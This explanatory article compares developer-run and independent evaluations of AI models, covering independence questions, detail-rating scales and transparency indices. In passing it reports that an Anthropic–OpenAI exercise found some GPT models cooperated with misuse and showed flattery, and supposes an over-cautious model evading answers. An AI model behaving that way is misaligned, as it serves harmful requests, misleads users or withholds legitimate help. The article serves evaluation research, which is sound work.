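# First-party and third-party evaluations of AI models: who runs them, how detailed they are, and how far developers' own reports can be trusted

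## What first-party and third-party evaluations are, and how to tell them apart

An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The best known are foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A company that releases such a model usually publishes test results with it. Universities, nonprofits, government institutes and the operators of ranking websites also test many of the same models, mostly after release. Results of both kinds differ in how fully they describe the test, how accurate they are, and how independent the tester was. These properties are separate, so an independent tester can still get a number wrong, and a long, careful report can come from an interested party. Independence comes first here because it depends on who did what, which a reader can often establish without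 technical knowledge.

### Basic terms

To evaluate a model, researchers typically give it a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, and others look for unwanted behaviour. A benchmark is a standardised evaluation with a fixed dataset, set of tasks and scoring rule, which makes results for different models comparable. A familiar example is MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. A leaderboard is a web page that ranks models by benchmark scores or by the votes of users who compare answers.

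A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new model and reports evaluations of it. Model cards, technical reports and launch blog posts do much the same job, and the term "release report" covers all of them. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) observe that people who choose a model tend to rely on these documents instead of running tests themselves, partly because reading a reported score takes no computing power. They examined 186 release reports and 248 sources that appeared after release, and rated each from 0 to 3 for detail. They focused on social impact evaluation, which covers tests and disclosures about bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of the people who label data and moderate content.

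An audit is narrower than an evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation behind it. An audit examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to assure someone else that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Most of what developers and outsiders publish about models is evaluation and falls well short of an audit. However, the terms "first-party" and "third-party" come from auditing and have caused some confusion.

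### First, second and third parties

A first-party evaluation is a test run by the model's developer. A third-party evaluation is a test run by an organisation that neither developed the model nor belongs to its developer. A third-party evaluation is cooperative if the developer arranges the outside organisation's access to the model, often before release. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, made the usual complaint about first-party evaluations at an October 2024 workshop, that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

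Auditors also use the term "second party", but they disagree about who it refers to. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the other side of a contract, or someone that side hires. A public agency that buys facial recognition software and checks it for bias would be a second party. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses the term for contractors who work for the developer, including the big accounting firms. In *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), the second party may be a different team in the same company, a related organisation, or a customer with inside information. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) doesn't use the term and divides auditors into internal, external and third-party ones. The audited organisation hires the external auditors but not the third-party ones.

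These schemes can classify the same audit differently. In 2018 Facebook engaged a nonprofit, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. Raji and colleagues give this as an example of a third-party audit. Under the definition in *Addressing the regulatory gap*, it looks like a second-party audit because the auditor had a contract with the company. In the terms of *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, it was external. Such differences may help explain why Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, found claims of first-, second- or third-party auditing difficult to verify.

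Dividing evaluators into the developer and everyone else avoids confusion over the second party, but it groups together evaluators with very different ties to the developer. A consultancy paid by the developer and a university group that has never spoken to it both count as third parties. Separating them requires a finer classification.

### Five questions to ask of any result

Who ran an evaluation determines whether it is first-party or third-party. To judge how independent it was, readers also need to know who designed the test, who supplied access to the model, who paid, and who decided what to publish.

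Design matters because a test can reveal only the failures it is designed to detect. Raji and colleagues observe that auditors inside companies sometimes favour concerns that are easy to measure, and cite criticism of Twitter, Facebook and the hiring-software firm HireVue for concentrating on fairness at the expense of privacy, misinformation and whether the product worked at all. The organisation that runs the test then chooses the harness, which is the software that surrounds the model during a test and controls its prompts, tools, memory and limits on attempts. Two organisations can get different scores for the same model on the same benchmark solely because they used different harnesses.

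Many outside evaluations are not wholly independent because the evaluators rely on the developer for access. Anyone with an account can usually send questions to a model after release, but before release only the developer can grant access, and it sets the terms. For example, OpenAI controlled how long SecureBio, a third-party nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had with its Astra model before release. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to five business days, that SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, and that it ultimately got four days, NPR reports.

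An evaluator can benefit from a developer without receiving a fee. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do unaided, says it takes no payment from AI companies or their staff. But it discloses that it uses their products without paying for all the computing power. It says this and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. An evaluator may also have other business with a developer. Accenture, whose staff are to work inside Anthropic as evaluators, already has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to business customers.

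Readers can easily overlook who controls publication, because they see only what was published. HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its software, then managed the release of the findings itself. Conflicting accounts followed, which Raji and colleagues use to argue that a client can manipulate even a hired outsider's work by controlling its release. Companies can also control what their own researchers publish. Raji and colleagues cite Google, which blocked publication of a critique of large language models by its own staff and later dismissed them.

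An evaluation can therefore count as third-party on one of the questions but not on another. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI, speaking at the 2024 workshop, described three kinds of outside work at her company: red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) by experts whom OpenAI recruits, assessments by specialist bodies such as the government AI safety institutes, and independent research that OpenAI supports or collaborates on. Outsiders do the testing or research in all three, but the developer's role in choosing them, giving them access and supporting their work varies a good deal.

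### The hard cases

The table gives the usual answers for five situations in which readers often mistake one kind of evaluation for the other.

| Situation | Designed | Ran | Supplied access | Paid | Decided what to publish | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer runs a public benchmark on its own model | Outside group | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | First-party |
| System card summarises an outside test | Usually the outside body | Outside body | Developer | Varies | Developer, for the summary | Third-party test, first-party account |
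| Developer tests a rival's model | Testing developer | Testing developer | Rival | Usually the testing developer | Testing developer | Third-party |
| Leaderboard copies developers' scores | Varies | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, then the operator | First-party |
| Developer's staff publish a later paper on its model | Varies | Developer | Developer | Usually the developer | Developer | First-party |

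When a developer runs a well-known benchmark on its own model, the score gains some of the credibility of the people who wrote the benchmark, even though they may have had no part in the run. They wrote the questions, but the developer chose the harness, decided how many attempts to allow, and could leave out a disappointing result. Clearview AI provided a crude example when it claimed that its facial recognition product was 100% accurate for all demographic groups by the methodology of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Even if the methodology was the ACLU's, the claim was not an ACLU finding.

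System cards frequently refer to third-party benchmarks and findings, as *Frontier AI Auditing* notes, and some of those findings rest on non-public information. Although an outsider ran the test, the developer writes the account of it and chooses what to include. Some evaluators publish their full reports on their own websites, so readers can compare the two. Otherwise, readers have only the developer's word for what the outsider found. Reuel and colleagues label a result as first-party if the model's provider reported it, so they would count such a summary as first-party even though the test was third-party. This rule works for most results, because the same organisation ran the test and reported it.

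**A developer tests a rival.** In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in parallel on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) covers Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. Both companies used the developer interfaces open to any paying programmer, but each relaxed some of the safety filters around its models so that the other's tests could run. They also exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings.

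This makes the exercise a cooperative third-party evaluation, though of released models, and OpenAI (2025) could reasonably call Anthropic's findings "external validation". But Anthropic is a commercial competitor with a reason to find faults and, because the arrangement was reciprocal, also a reason to be polite about them. It would be hard to show from the published results that either motive prevailed. Anthropic's team judged o3 and o4-mini to be as well behaved as Anthropic's own models overall, or better, but reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with misuse to a worrying degree.

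The more visible distortions came from the design of the tests. Anthropic had built its main harness for Claude, and it passed tool calls to the models as plain text instead of using OpenAI's own mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all transcripts. Bowman and colleagues blame their own set-up for this and think it had little effect on the findings about misuse or flattery but complicated the most tool-heavy scenarios. One of OpenAI's test sets used prompts that its testers had found by probing OpenAI's own models for weaknesses. The Claude models did better than o3 on these prompts, which OpenAI says it expected, given where they came from. A rival's model can therefore look worse than it is in an unfamiliar harness, or look better on prompts chosen to expose the weaknesses of the developer's own models. A neutral nonprofit that ran the same tests unchanged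 would have reproduced both effects. Both companies warned against treating the numbers as exact comparisons.

OpenAI's post reported results for Claude alongside results for OpenAI's own models. The Claude results are third-party and the GPT results are first-party, even though the same team ran the same tests on both.

Some leaderboard operators run every model themselves. Others copy figures from developers' announcements, so an independent website ends up displaying first-party results. Readers can easily mistake these for independent confirmation, particularly when news stories repeat the ranking. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the market for benchmark results, and in its simulation scores reach customers both directly from leaderboards and through press coverage. The same number in a system card, on a leaderboard and in a newspaper may therefore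 come from a single test. Reuel and colleagues guarded against double counting by merging a web page, a paper and a leaderboard into one entry when all of them presented the same experiments, though they concede that vague reporting may have hidden some duplicates. Readers can make a similar check by looking for the leaderboard operator's statement of how it obtained each score. If there isn't one, it is safer to assume that the score came from the developer.

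### Who ran a test and when it appeared

The last row of the table, the later paper by a developer's own staff, shows that an evaluation published well after a model's release isn't necessarily independent. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 with no accompanying report, and first-party fairness results followed a year and a half later. Information on the environmental impact of Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral's Mistral Large came out roughly six to eighteen months after release. A reader who found these results in the academic literature on the models could mistake them for outside work.

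The main study needs the same care. Its abstract describes the 248 post-release sources as third-party, but a footnote divides them into 211 that were wholly third-party, 17 that were wholly first-party, and 20 that were mixed because a developer reported on both its own model and other companies' models. About 15% of the post-release sources therefore contain a developer's results for its own model. This does not necessarily invalidate the comparison between first-party and third-party results, because Reuel and colleagues labeled individual results rather than whole documents. But "post-release" and "third-party" are not interchangeable in their figures.

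They list 1,302 first-party entries from release reports and 191 from later sources. The 1,302 entries are ratings of 186 reports on seven topics each, and many are zeros because the report contained nothing on that topic. The two counts therefore don't show that developers publish almost everything at launch, or how often they publish later.

Independent testing can also happen before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before launch and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Reuel and colleagues considered cooperative reports from the UK institute, METR and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, but excluded them because they covered subjects such as biosecurity. The study's third-party figures therefore describe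 outside work on social impacts, and we can't use them to judge how well pre-release safety testers report.

### What each side is placed to do

Developers have information that outsiders can only estimate or wait for them to disclose. They know what went into the training data, how much computing power a model used, what it cost, and who labelled the data and under what conditions. They also have versions of a model that are never released, and some systems that they use only internally. But developers lack some information too. One model developer told Reuel and colleagues in an interview that environmental impact depends on where the data centre is, and that some companies that rent out computing power won't disclose the postcode.

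Most outside evaluators have black-box access, meaning they can question a model and read its answers but cannot inspect its internal workings. That is enough for many purposes. For example, an outsider can tell just as well as the developer can whether a model repeats stereotypes or performs worse in one language than in another, because both show in its answers.

Outside evaluators are freer to choose which questions to ask. As Raji and colleagues put it, a company that makes software for the police naturally attends to what its police customers want, while the people being policed may want to know something else. Outsiders can also raise questions that government testers have missed. For years the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government body with no product to sell, regularly tested facial recognition systems without measuring how results differed between demographic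 groups. An outside project called Gender Shades raised the issue. By the figure that Raji and colleagues quote, the systems misidentified Asian and African American people at up to 100 times the rate for white men.

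## Rating how detailed a report is

A report's detail is easier to rate than its accuracy, because a rater needs only the report and a list of things to look for. Several research groups have drawn up such lists, but they differ on what a full report contains and on how much credit a developer deserves for admitting that it ran no test.

### The scale from 0 to 3

Reuel and colleagues treated everything a developer published at launch as one report, and they counted several sizes of a model released together as a single release. They scored what each report contained on each of seven social impact topics, so the same launch can earn a 3 for bias and a 0 for privacy.

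For five of the seven topics, the criteria are:

- 0: The report leaves the topic out, or refers to it only in general terms, with no details of an evaluation.
- 1: The report mentions the topic vaguely. The scoring guide gives "We check for X" and "Our model can exhibit X" as examples.
- 2: The report contains something concrete about the methods or results, such as a percentage on a named benchmark, but too little about how the developer got it.
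- 3: The report describes the evaluation fully enough for a reader to understand it, reproduce it, or both. Where they apply, it covers the dataset, the metric, the design of the experiment and the people who judged the answers. It also puts the results in context, with assumptions, limitations and practical implications.

Because the definition of the top level includes "or both", a score of 3 doesn't guarantee that an outsider could rerun the evaluation. A reader may fully understand a test but be unable to repeat it, for instance because the developer keeps the questions private.

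Environmental and financial costs need different criteria, because developers get figures for electricity use and spending from their records rather than from a benchmark. A report also earns a 1 here if it gives technical details that would let someone else estimate the cost, such as the type of processor, the length of the training run or the number of calculations. It earns a 2 for a figure that covers a substantial part of developing or hosting the model, and a 3 if it also explains the context and how the developer derived the figure. A developer that wrote "we trained the model on 512 processors for 20 days" would get a 1. Adding that training emitted 60 tonnes of carbon dioxide would raise the score to 2, and showing how it calculated the 60 tonnes from metered power and the local electricity supply would raise it to 3. Reuel and colleagues ignored the prices that developers charge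 customers, which reflect product strategy more than cost, but counted outsiders' estimates of what it costs to complete a particular task with a model.

The most debatable rule gives a developer that writes "we did not test for bias" a 0, the same score as one that never mentions bias. One defense of the rule is that the scale measures how much readers can learn about evaluations, and here there is no evaluation to learn about. The rule also prevents developers from collecting points by listing everything they left undone. But an admission is more useful to a customer than silence, because the customer then knows that nobody at the company has checked. If the developer says nothing, it may have tested the model and kept the result to itself. A developer can also score 1 by writing "Our model can exhibit bias," which anyone could write without running a test, and so outscore one that frankly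 admits it didn't test. In practice the rule changed no scores, because Reuel and colleagues never came across such an admission.

### One bias test, reported four ways

The four passages below are fictional. They describe the same test, in which a model reads about two workers and has to decide which one a pronoun refers to.

| Score | Passage | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "We care about fairness and want our model to work well for everyone." | Nothing about a test |
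| 1 | "We tested the model for gender stereotypes before release." | The fact that a test took place |
| 2 | "We tested the model for gender stereotypes before release. It gave a stereotyped answer to 12% of the questions in our Occupations benchmark." | A result on a named test |
| 3 | The same, followed by: "The benchmark has 1,000 English questions, which we have published. Each describes two workers, such as a nurse and an engineer, and asks which of them 'he' or 'she' refers to. The text never settles this, so the right answer is always 'can't tell'. We count an answer as stereotyped if it links 'she' to the job that more women do, or 'he' to the job that more men do, according to national employment figures. We asked each question once, with no extra instructions and with the randomness of the model's answers set to zero. Two people checked the scoring. The benchmark leaves out other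 languages and non-binary people, and a low figure doesn't show that the model would treat job applicants fairly." | The questions, the metric, the procedure, the checkers and the limitations |

A developer needs to add only one short sentence to raise a report's rating from 0 to 1, and only one number to raise it from 1 to 2. Readers can do little with that number. If it is 12%, for example, they can't tell whether that is high or what the model answered the rest of the time.

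The last step requires several facts, and a real report may contain only some of them. Suppose the developer had described the questions and the procedure but left out the limitations. One rater might give the report a 3 because an outsider could repeat the test, while another might give it a 2 because the result lacks context. Both could use the scoring guide to defend their scores, so a study that uses this scale has to report how often its raters agree.

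### Checking the raters

Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research did the rating for Reuel and colleagues. Usually one person rated each item, with spot checks by hand. Two people independently scored a sample of 390 items, then discussed any disagreements, which a lead author settled. The sample consisted of 140 scores for release reports (20 models on seven topics each) and 250 scores drawn at random from the post-release sources.

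The two raters gave the same score to 333 of the 390 items (85.4%) and came within one point of each other on 375 (96.2%). They differed by two points on 13 items and by the full three points on two, where one rater found nothing on the topic and the other found a complete account.

Simple agreement percentages like these can make raters look more reliable than they are. About 92% of release reports scored 0 on data and moderation labour, so two people who assigned zeros at random at that rate would agree on about 85% of the reports.

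Krippendorff's alpha is a statistic that corrects for this. It compares how much the raters disagreed with how much they would have disagreed if someone had shuffled their scores at random:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The version that Reuel and colleagues used treats scores as ordered, so it counts a 0 against a 3 as a much worse disagreement than a 2 against a 3. It also works when different pairs of people rate different items, as they did here.

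Alpha was 0.75 for the release reports and 0.83 for the post-release sources, meaning that raters disagreed about a quarter and a sixth as much as chance would predict, respectively. Agreement may be lower for the release reports because many of them contain little detail. When a developer devotes one sentence to a topic, the rater has to decide whether it is a generic reference, scored 0, or a vague mention, scored 1.

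Disagreement is a bigger problem if some raters are consistently harsher than others, particularly if the harsh ones rate more of the developers' reports. Reuel and colleagues checked for this by adding each rater's severity to their statistical model, and then the difficulty of each item that two people had rated. In five of the seven topics, items varied more than raters did. On sensitive content, for example, the spread between items was 1.50 on the model's scale, against 0.31 between raters. Much of the disagreement therefore came from passages that were hard to classify. Developers' own results still scored lower than outsiders' after both adjustments.

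Raters can agree closely and still be wrong, because they can misread a guide in the same way or share a bias. Reuel and colleagues disclose that some members of the research coalition behind the study, including co-authors, had worked on models or evaluations in the dataset. They say they applied the same procedure to all the material. Double rating would catch the bias if one rater favoured a colleague's work, but it would miss it if both raters did.

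### Yes-or-no questions and checklists

A list of yes-or-no questions leaves raters less room for judgement than a scale does. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 such questions, called indicators. Thirty-four concern the data, computing power and other resources behind a company's flagship model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. Each indicator has notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a sufficient disclosure.

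The index separates facts that the 0–3 scale combines, so readers can see which ones a company left out. One indicator covers whether the developer evaluated the model's capabilities before release and published the results at launch. Another covers whether it published the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat the evaluation. A third covers train-test overlap, which is the amount of test material that was also in the training data and that the model might have memorised. In 2025 no company adequately disclosed train-test overlap, even though most published many evaluation results.

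The drawback is that every indicator carries the same weight. A company gets as much credit for describing how it organises its staff as for reporting train-test overlap, and a disclosure that narrowly misses the criteria scores the same as no disclosure. The index also rates companies, so readers can learn little from a high total about how well a company reported any particular test. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, but a reader interested in one bias evaluation would still have to check the individual indicators and then the report.

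Scores from different years are also hard to compare. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues interpret as a decline in transparency, but they had also rewritten the indicators and added companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's official page, confirms that the team made several indicators stricter, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test. The harder test can't explain the whole fall, because some companies stopped publishing information they had published before. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

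A checklist for a single subject can be more specific. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin and colleagues (2025) proposed one for tests of whether a model has dangerous capabilities in chemistry and biology. They wrote it because reports in this field often contain too little information for a third party to vouch for the quality of the tests. The checklist has 28 criteria in six categories, along with "gold standard" passages that show what they consider exemplary reporting. Developers can use it while writing a report, and outsiders can use it to judge a finished one.

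The gold standard passages leave less room for disagreement, because raters can compare a report with a worked example instead of having to decide what "sufficient detail" means. But someone has to write a new checklist for every subject, since criteria written for biological weapons tests can't simply be reused for a test of stereotypes. McCaslin and colleagues expect to revise even the original checklist as the science develops.

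*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with the checklist. The reports all came out before the checklist existed, so the comparison can provide a baseline but can't show that a developer ignored it. The paper also notes that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with selected outside bodies, such as national AI safety institutes. These bodies may therefore have seen details that a public report leaves out, but nobody else can check those details or suggest improvements.

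### Templates for the context of a test

Readers need to know the circumstances of an evaluation as well as its technical details. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for reporting both, based on 25 earlier papers. It has six features: who the auditors were, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed the work. Under its three principles, auditors should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limitations throughout. The template is useful for judging auditors' independence because it explicitly covers payment and access.

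Staufer and colleagues used the template to score 20 reports on leading models, published between 2023 and 2025. They gave each of the nine components 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for comprehensive reporting. The average score was 0.86. Reports did best on limitations (1.30) and on what the auditors had evaluated (1.25), and worst on access and resources (0.35) and on how auditors were chosen and paid (0.15). Only three of the 20 described the auditors' background.

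The template and the 0–3 scale treat an admitted gap in opposite ways. Under the template, a report that says it had no outside review, and justifies this, earns the full 2 for review. This makes sense for a template about context, because readers who know there was no outside review can take that into account. But the same paragraph could get full marks under the template and zero on the 0–3 scale, so readers should check which rule applies before comparing ratings.

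Seven of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues scored came from METR, Apollo or the UK's AI Security Institute, which are among the pre-release testers that the main study left out. Averaging the published scores gives about 1.0 for those seven and 0.8 for the 13 by developers. On the 0–3 scale, outsiders averaged 2.64 and developers 0.77. The samples, subjects and criteria all differ, and 20 hand-picked reports are limited evidence. Still, the scores are a reason not to assume that every outside evaluator reports as fully as the academics who study bias. Outside evaluators who describe their methods well may disclose little about their access and pay.

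### Counting documented fields

All these methods require people to read reports, which limits how many they can cover. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) describes a more automated tool that collects published results from existing databases and leaderboards and checks what information accompanies each one. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results, and it shows readers four signals.

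| Signal | Question | How the tool answers it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone else rerun the test? | Looks for the settings used with the model, and lists any that are missing | Ignores random seeds and hardware |
| Completeness | How well documented is the benchmark? | Calculates the share of 28 fields with information in them | Measures documentation, not rigour |
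| Provenance | Who reported the result? | Labels the source as first-party or third-party, and lists known risks of the benchmark | Relies on evaluators to state their own ties to the developer |
| Comparability | Can readers compare two scores? | Flags scores for the same model and benchmark that differ by more than 5%, along with differences in set-up | Ignores chance variation between runs |

The reproducibility signal requires only two settings for an ordinary benchmark: the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. For tests in which a model acts as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps, it also requires a plan and limits for the run. Even so, 96.5% of results lacked at least one required setting.

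The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, a guide to the tool, reports that only about 3% of scores have complete documentation of their set-up. The guide shows one model page with a badge that reads "36%, 14 / 39 reported", meaning that 14 of the model's 39 results are documented. It advises readers to treat a low figure as a sign that claims are hard to verify. The badge is quick to read, but it doesn't show whether the model is safe or whether its 14 documented results are good. Reuel, Chim and colleagues deliberately give no grades, pass marks or rankings.

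A benchmark can be well documented even when the scores reported on it are not. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has information in 26 of the 28 completeness fields, so a reader can find out what it tests and how its creators meant people to use it. Yet 98% of the 5,079 reported results on MMLU-Pro lack a setting needed to repeat them.

Completeness also depends heavily on the tool's own sources. Most of the information about benchmarks comes from automatically generated cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have one. The median benchmark scored 10.7%. Among the benchmarks used to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% and the rest 11%. A low score may therefore mean that nobody has generated a card yet, even if the benchmark's creators wrote a thorough paper.

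The policymakers' guide makes this harder to notice. It describes completeness as whether anyone evaluated the relevant risks, but the tool counts fields of documentation about a benchmark. The guide also tells readers to treat an undisclosed detail as a claim that someone chose not to make. Reuel, Chim and colleagues are more careful. They allow that a detail may be missing because nobody recorded it, and a blank field can't show whether that happened or someone left it out on purpose.

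Automated tools can also make errors, because they have to recognise when different names refer to the same model or benchmark. Reuel, Chim and colleagues checked 200 model names and 200 benchmark names by hand, and found that their tool had matched 98.3% of the models correctly but only 77.4% of the benchmarks. A mistake can merge two different tests, or split one test in two and hide that several organisations ran it.

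Some of the same people worked on several of these designs. Anka Reuel is an author of the 0–3 scale, Audit Cards and Evaluation Cards, and Kevin Klyman worked on the scale, Evaluation Cards and the transparency index. Agreement among these projects about what reports leave out is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be.

### How ratings mislead

Scores from 0 to 3 are ordinal, so they rank reports but don't measure how far apart they are. The most common mistake is to treat the scores as quantities. Averaging them treats the step from silence to a vague sentence as equal to the step from a bare result to a full account, but nothing in the scoring guide makes those steps equal.

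The number assigned to each level can change which developer has the higher average. If one developer scores 0 and 3 on two topics and another scores 2 and 2, the second leads with an average of 2 against 1.5. If the top level counted as 6 instead, because a full account takes far more work than a bare result, the first developer would lead by 3 to 2, even though the order of the levels hadn't changed.

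One such pair in the published averages is ByteDance and Lightricks, which each had one model in the study by Reuel and colleagues and both average 0.29. ByteDance scored 2 for concrete information about sensitive content and 0 on the other topics. Lightricks scored 1 for environmental cost and 1 for financial cost, possibly for the same description of its hardware. Only ByteDance's report would help someone who wants to know whether a model produces hateful text.

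Reuel and colleagues deal with this by adding an ordinal regression to their averages. The regression doesn't need equal steps between levels, because it assumes that detail varies continuously and estimates from the data where one level ends and the next begins. Even without it, the averages show that outsiders score higher than developers. Outsiders average 2.64 on a scale that ends at 3, so at least 64% of their scores must be 3s, compared with at most 26% for developers, who average 0.77. Similar arithmetic works for the lower levels, so no set of values that keeps the levels in order could put developers ahead. The averages can't support a claim that outsiders report "three times as much" detail, however.

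Ratings can also reward length. No scheme described here counts words, but a long document has more room to mention an assumption or a limitation. Staufer and colleagues scored the technical papers and the model cards for Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2 separately, and the paper scored higher than the card for both models (1.11 to 0.78 for Llama 3 and 0.67 to 0.56 for Gemma 2). A rater who read only the Llama 3 card would have underestimated what Meta had published. Scoring all the launch documents together, as Reuel and colleagues did, avoids that problem but favours developers that publish a lot. A short report can still score well, since the fictional passage that earned a 3 has fewer than 200 words.

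Companies can also raise their scores by cooperating with the raters. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they prepared their own transparency reports for the index and engaged with its team. In the 2024 edition, information that companies first disclosed in those reports accounted for roughly half the points of AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer. These disclosures served the index's purpose of informing the public, but a low score may partly reflect a company's reluctance to prepare a report. In 2025, the raters had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies.

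The most serious error is to treat a detailed report as evidence of a good test. Reuel and colleagues say they assessed only whether developers and outsiders reported evaluations, not whether the methods were sound. Staufer and colleagues likewise rated the thoroughness of reports rather than the quality of the audits. Both ratings differ from the assurance levels that some people propose for audits, which concern how far an auditor has verified a company's claims. Reuel, Chim and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a high completeness score as proof of a rigorous evaluation, and say they can't fully prevent it.

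A detailed report can also be false. If the fictional developer had found that 30% of answers were stereotyped but reported 12%, its passage would still earn a 3. Only someone who reran the test could find the error.

The fictional test has a flaw even if the developer reports the result honestly. The right answer to every question is "can't tell", so a model that is too cautious to answer even when other texts make the answer plain would still get a perfect result, and the test can't distinguish fairness from evasion. Readers can spot this because the developer explained how the questions work. If the developer had published only the 12%, the report would have scored a 2, and nobody outside the company could have seen the problem.

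## What the ratings show: release reports compared with outside studies

Developers' results average 0.77 for detail on the scale from 0 to 3, and outsiders' results average 2.64. Reuel and colleagues first published their comparison in November 2025, with 183 post-release sources and averages of 0.72 and 2.62. The version they presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, had 248 sources, but the averages barely changed. The researchers assembled the two sets of results in different ways, so the gap between them is easy to misread.

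### How the researchers chose models and sources

Reuel and colleagues compiled their list of models from several public sources: the Foundation Model Transparency Index, SaferAI's monitoring of new releases, an overview of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the leaderboard LMArena, and a report by Concordia AI on safety work in China. They added developers they found in other leaderboards and technical reports. They included versions fine-tuned by the original developer but excluded those modified by others. The final list has 186 releases by 54 developers, dating from 2018 to the third quarter of 2025.

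The researchers searched for reports between July and October 2025. They went through each developer's website by hand, collecting technical reports, model cards, system cards, blog posts and press releases, then searched the site again with keywords for each topic. For outside work, they used Paperfinder, a search tool for academic papers, and kept peer-reviewed papers published from 2024 onward. They added relevant papers that team members already knew about. They found leaderboards through Google and Hugging Face and screened them by hand.

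These rules favour outsiders. A release report that contains nothing on a topic is still included and scores zero, whereas an outsider who published nothing is left out. Peer reviewers also tend to require a description of the methods, so a score posted on a website without one was less likely to be included.

The seven topics come from a list of social impacts that Irene Solaiman and colleagues published in 2023. That list separates properties of a model from its wider effects on people and society, such as inequality or loss of trust. The study covers only the properties, because developers control them and can often test them without knowing how customers will use the model. Two of the topics, bias and unequal performance, are easy to confuse. Bias means harmful associations, such as linking nursing with women. Unequal performance means the model works less well for some people, for instance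 because it recognizes some accents less accurately.

Some co-authors disclosed a conflict of interest because they had worked on models or evaluations in the dataset. The effect on the ratings is hard to predict, because someone who helped build a model might rate its release report generously, and someone who created an outside benchmark might do the same for papers that use it.

### Results by topic

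The table gives the results for each topic. The averages for release reports follow from the study's published averages by type of organisation.

| Topic | Release reports with nothing on it | Average score of release reports | Outside results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 50% | 0.9 | 1,388 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 0.5 | 164 |
| Environmental cost | 59% | 0.7 | 154 |
| Unequal performance | 65% | 0.7 | 386 |
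| Bias | 67% | 0.7 | 465 |
| Privacy | 83% | 0.3 | 162 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0.1 | 0 |

In the release reports, no topic averages as high as 1, the score for a vague mention. The average across all seven topics is about 0.56. The published figure of 0.77 is higher because it also includes results developers published after launch, which Reuel and colleagues found to be more comprehensive. Customers choosing a model at launch don't have those later results, so 0.56 better reflects what they can read.

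The last column counts results, and one source can supply many. For example, a leaderboard that tests 40 models for toxic language adds 40 results, all with much the same description of the method. The 2,719 outside results come from 231 sources, an average of about 12 each.

Sensitive content accounts for just over half of the outside results, so it has the most influence on the outside average of 2.64. Giving equal weight to each of the six topics that outsiders covered would lower that average to about 2.4, which is still much higher than any figure in the developers' column. The imbalance therefore explains only part of the gap.

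Outside evaluators report in most detail on bias and unequal performance. Based on the study's totals, their average rating is at least 2.8 on each topic. About two thirds of release reports omit bias, and a similar share omit unequal performance. A customer who wants to know whether a popular model stereotypes people will usually learn more from academic papers than from the system card.

Financial cost is an exception to the general pattern, and neither outsiders nor developers report much about it. The same totals imply that outsiders average only about 1 on it, compared with 0.5 in release reports. Outsiders rarely know what a developer spent, and developers seldom publish it.

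Outside evaluations of environmental impact are detailed but cover few models. The dataset contains none for any Anthropic model, and Anthropic's nine release reports all score 0 on the topic, so a reader could not use it to compare Claude's carbon emissions with a rival's. Much more information is available on Meta's models, mainly because Meta reports the figures itself.

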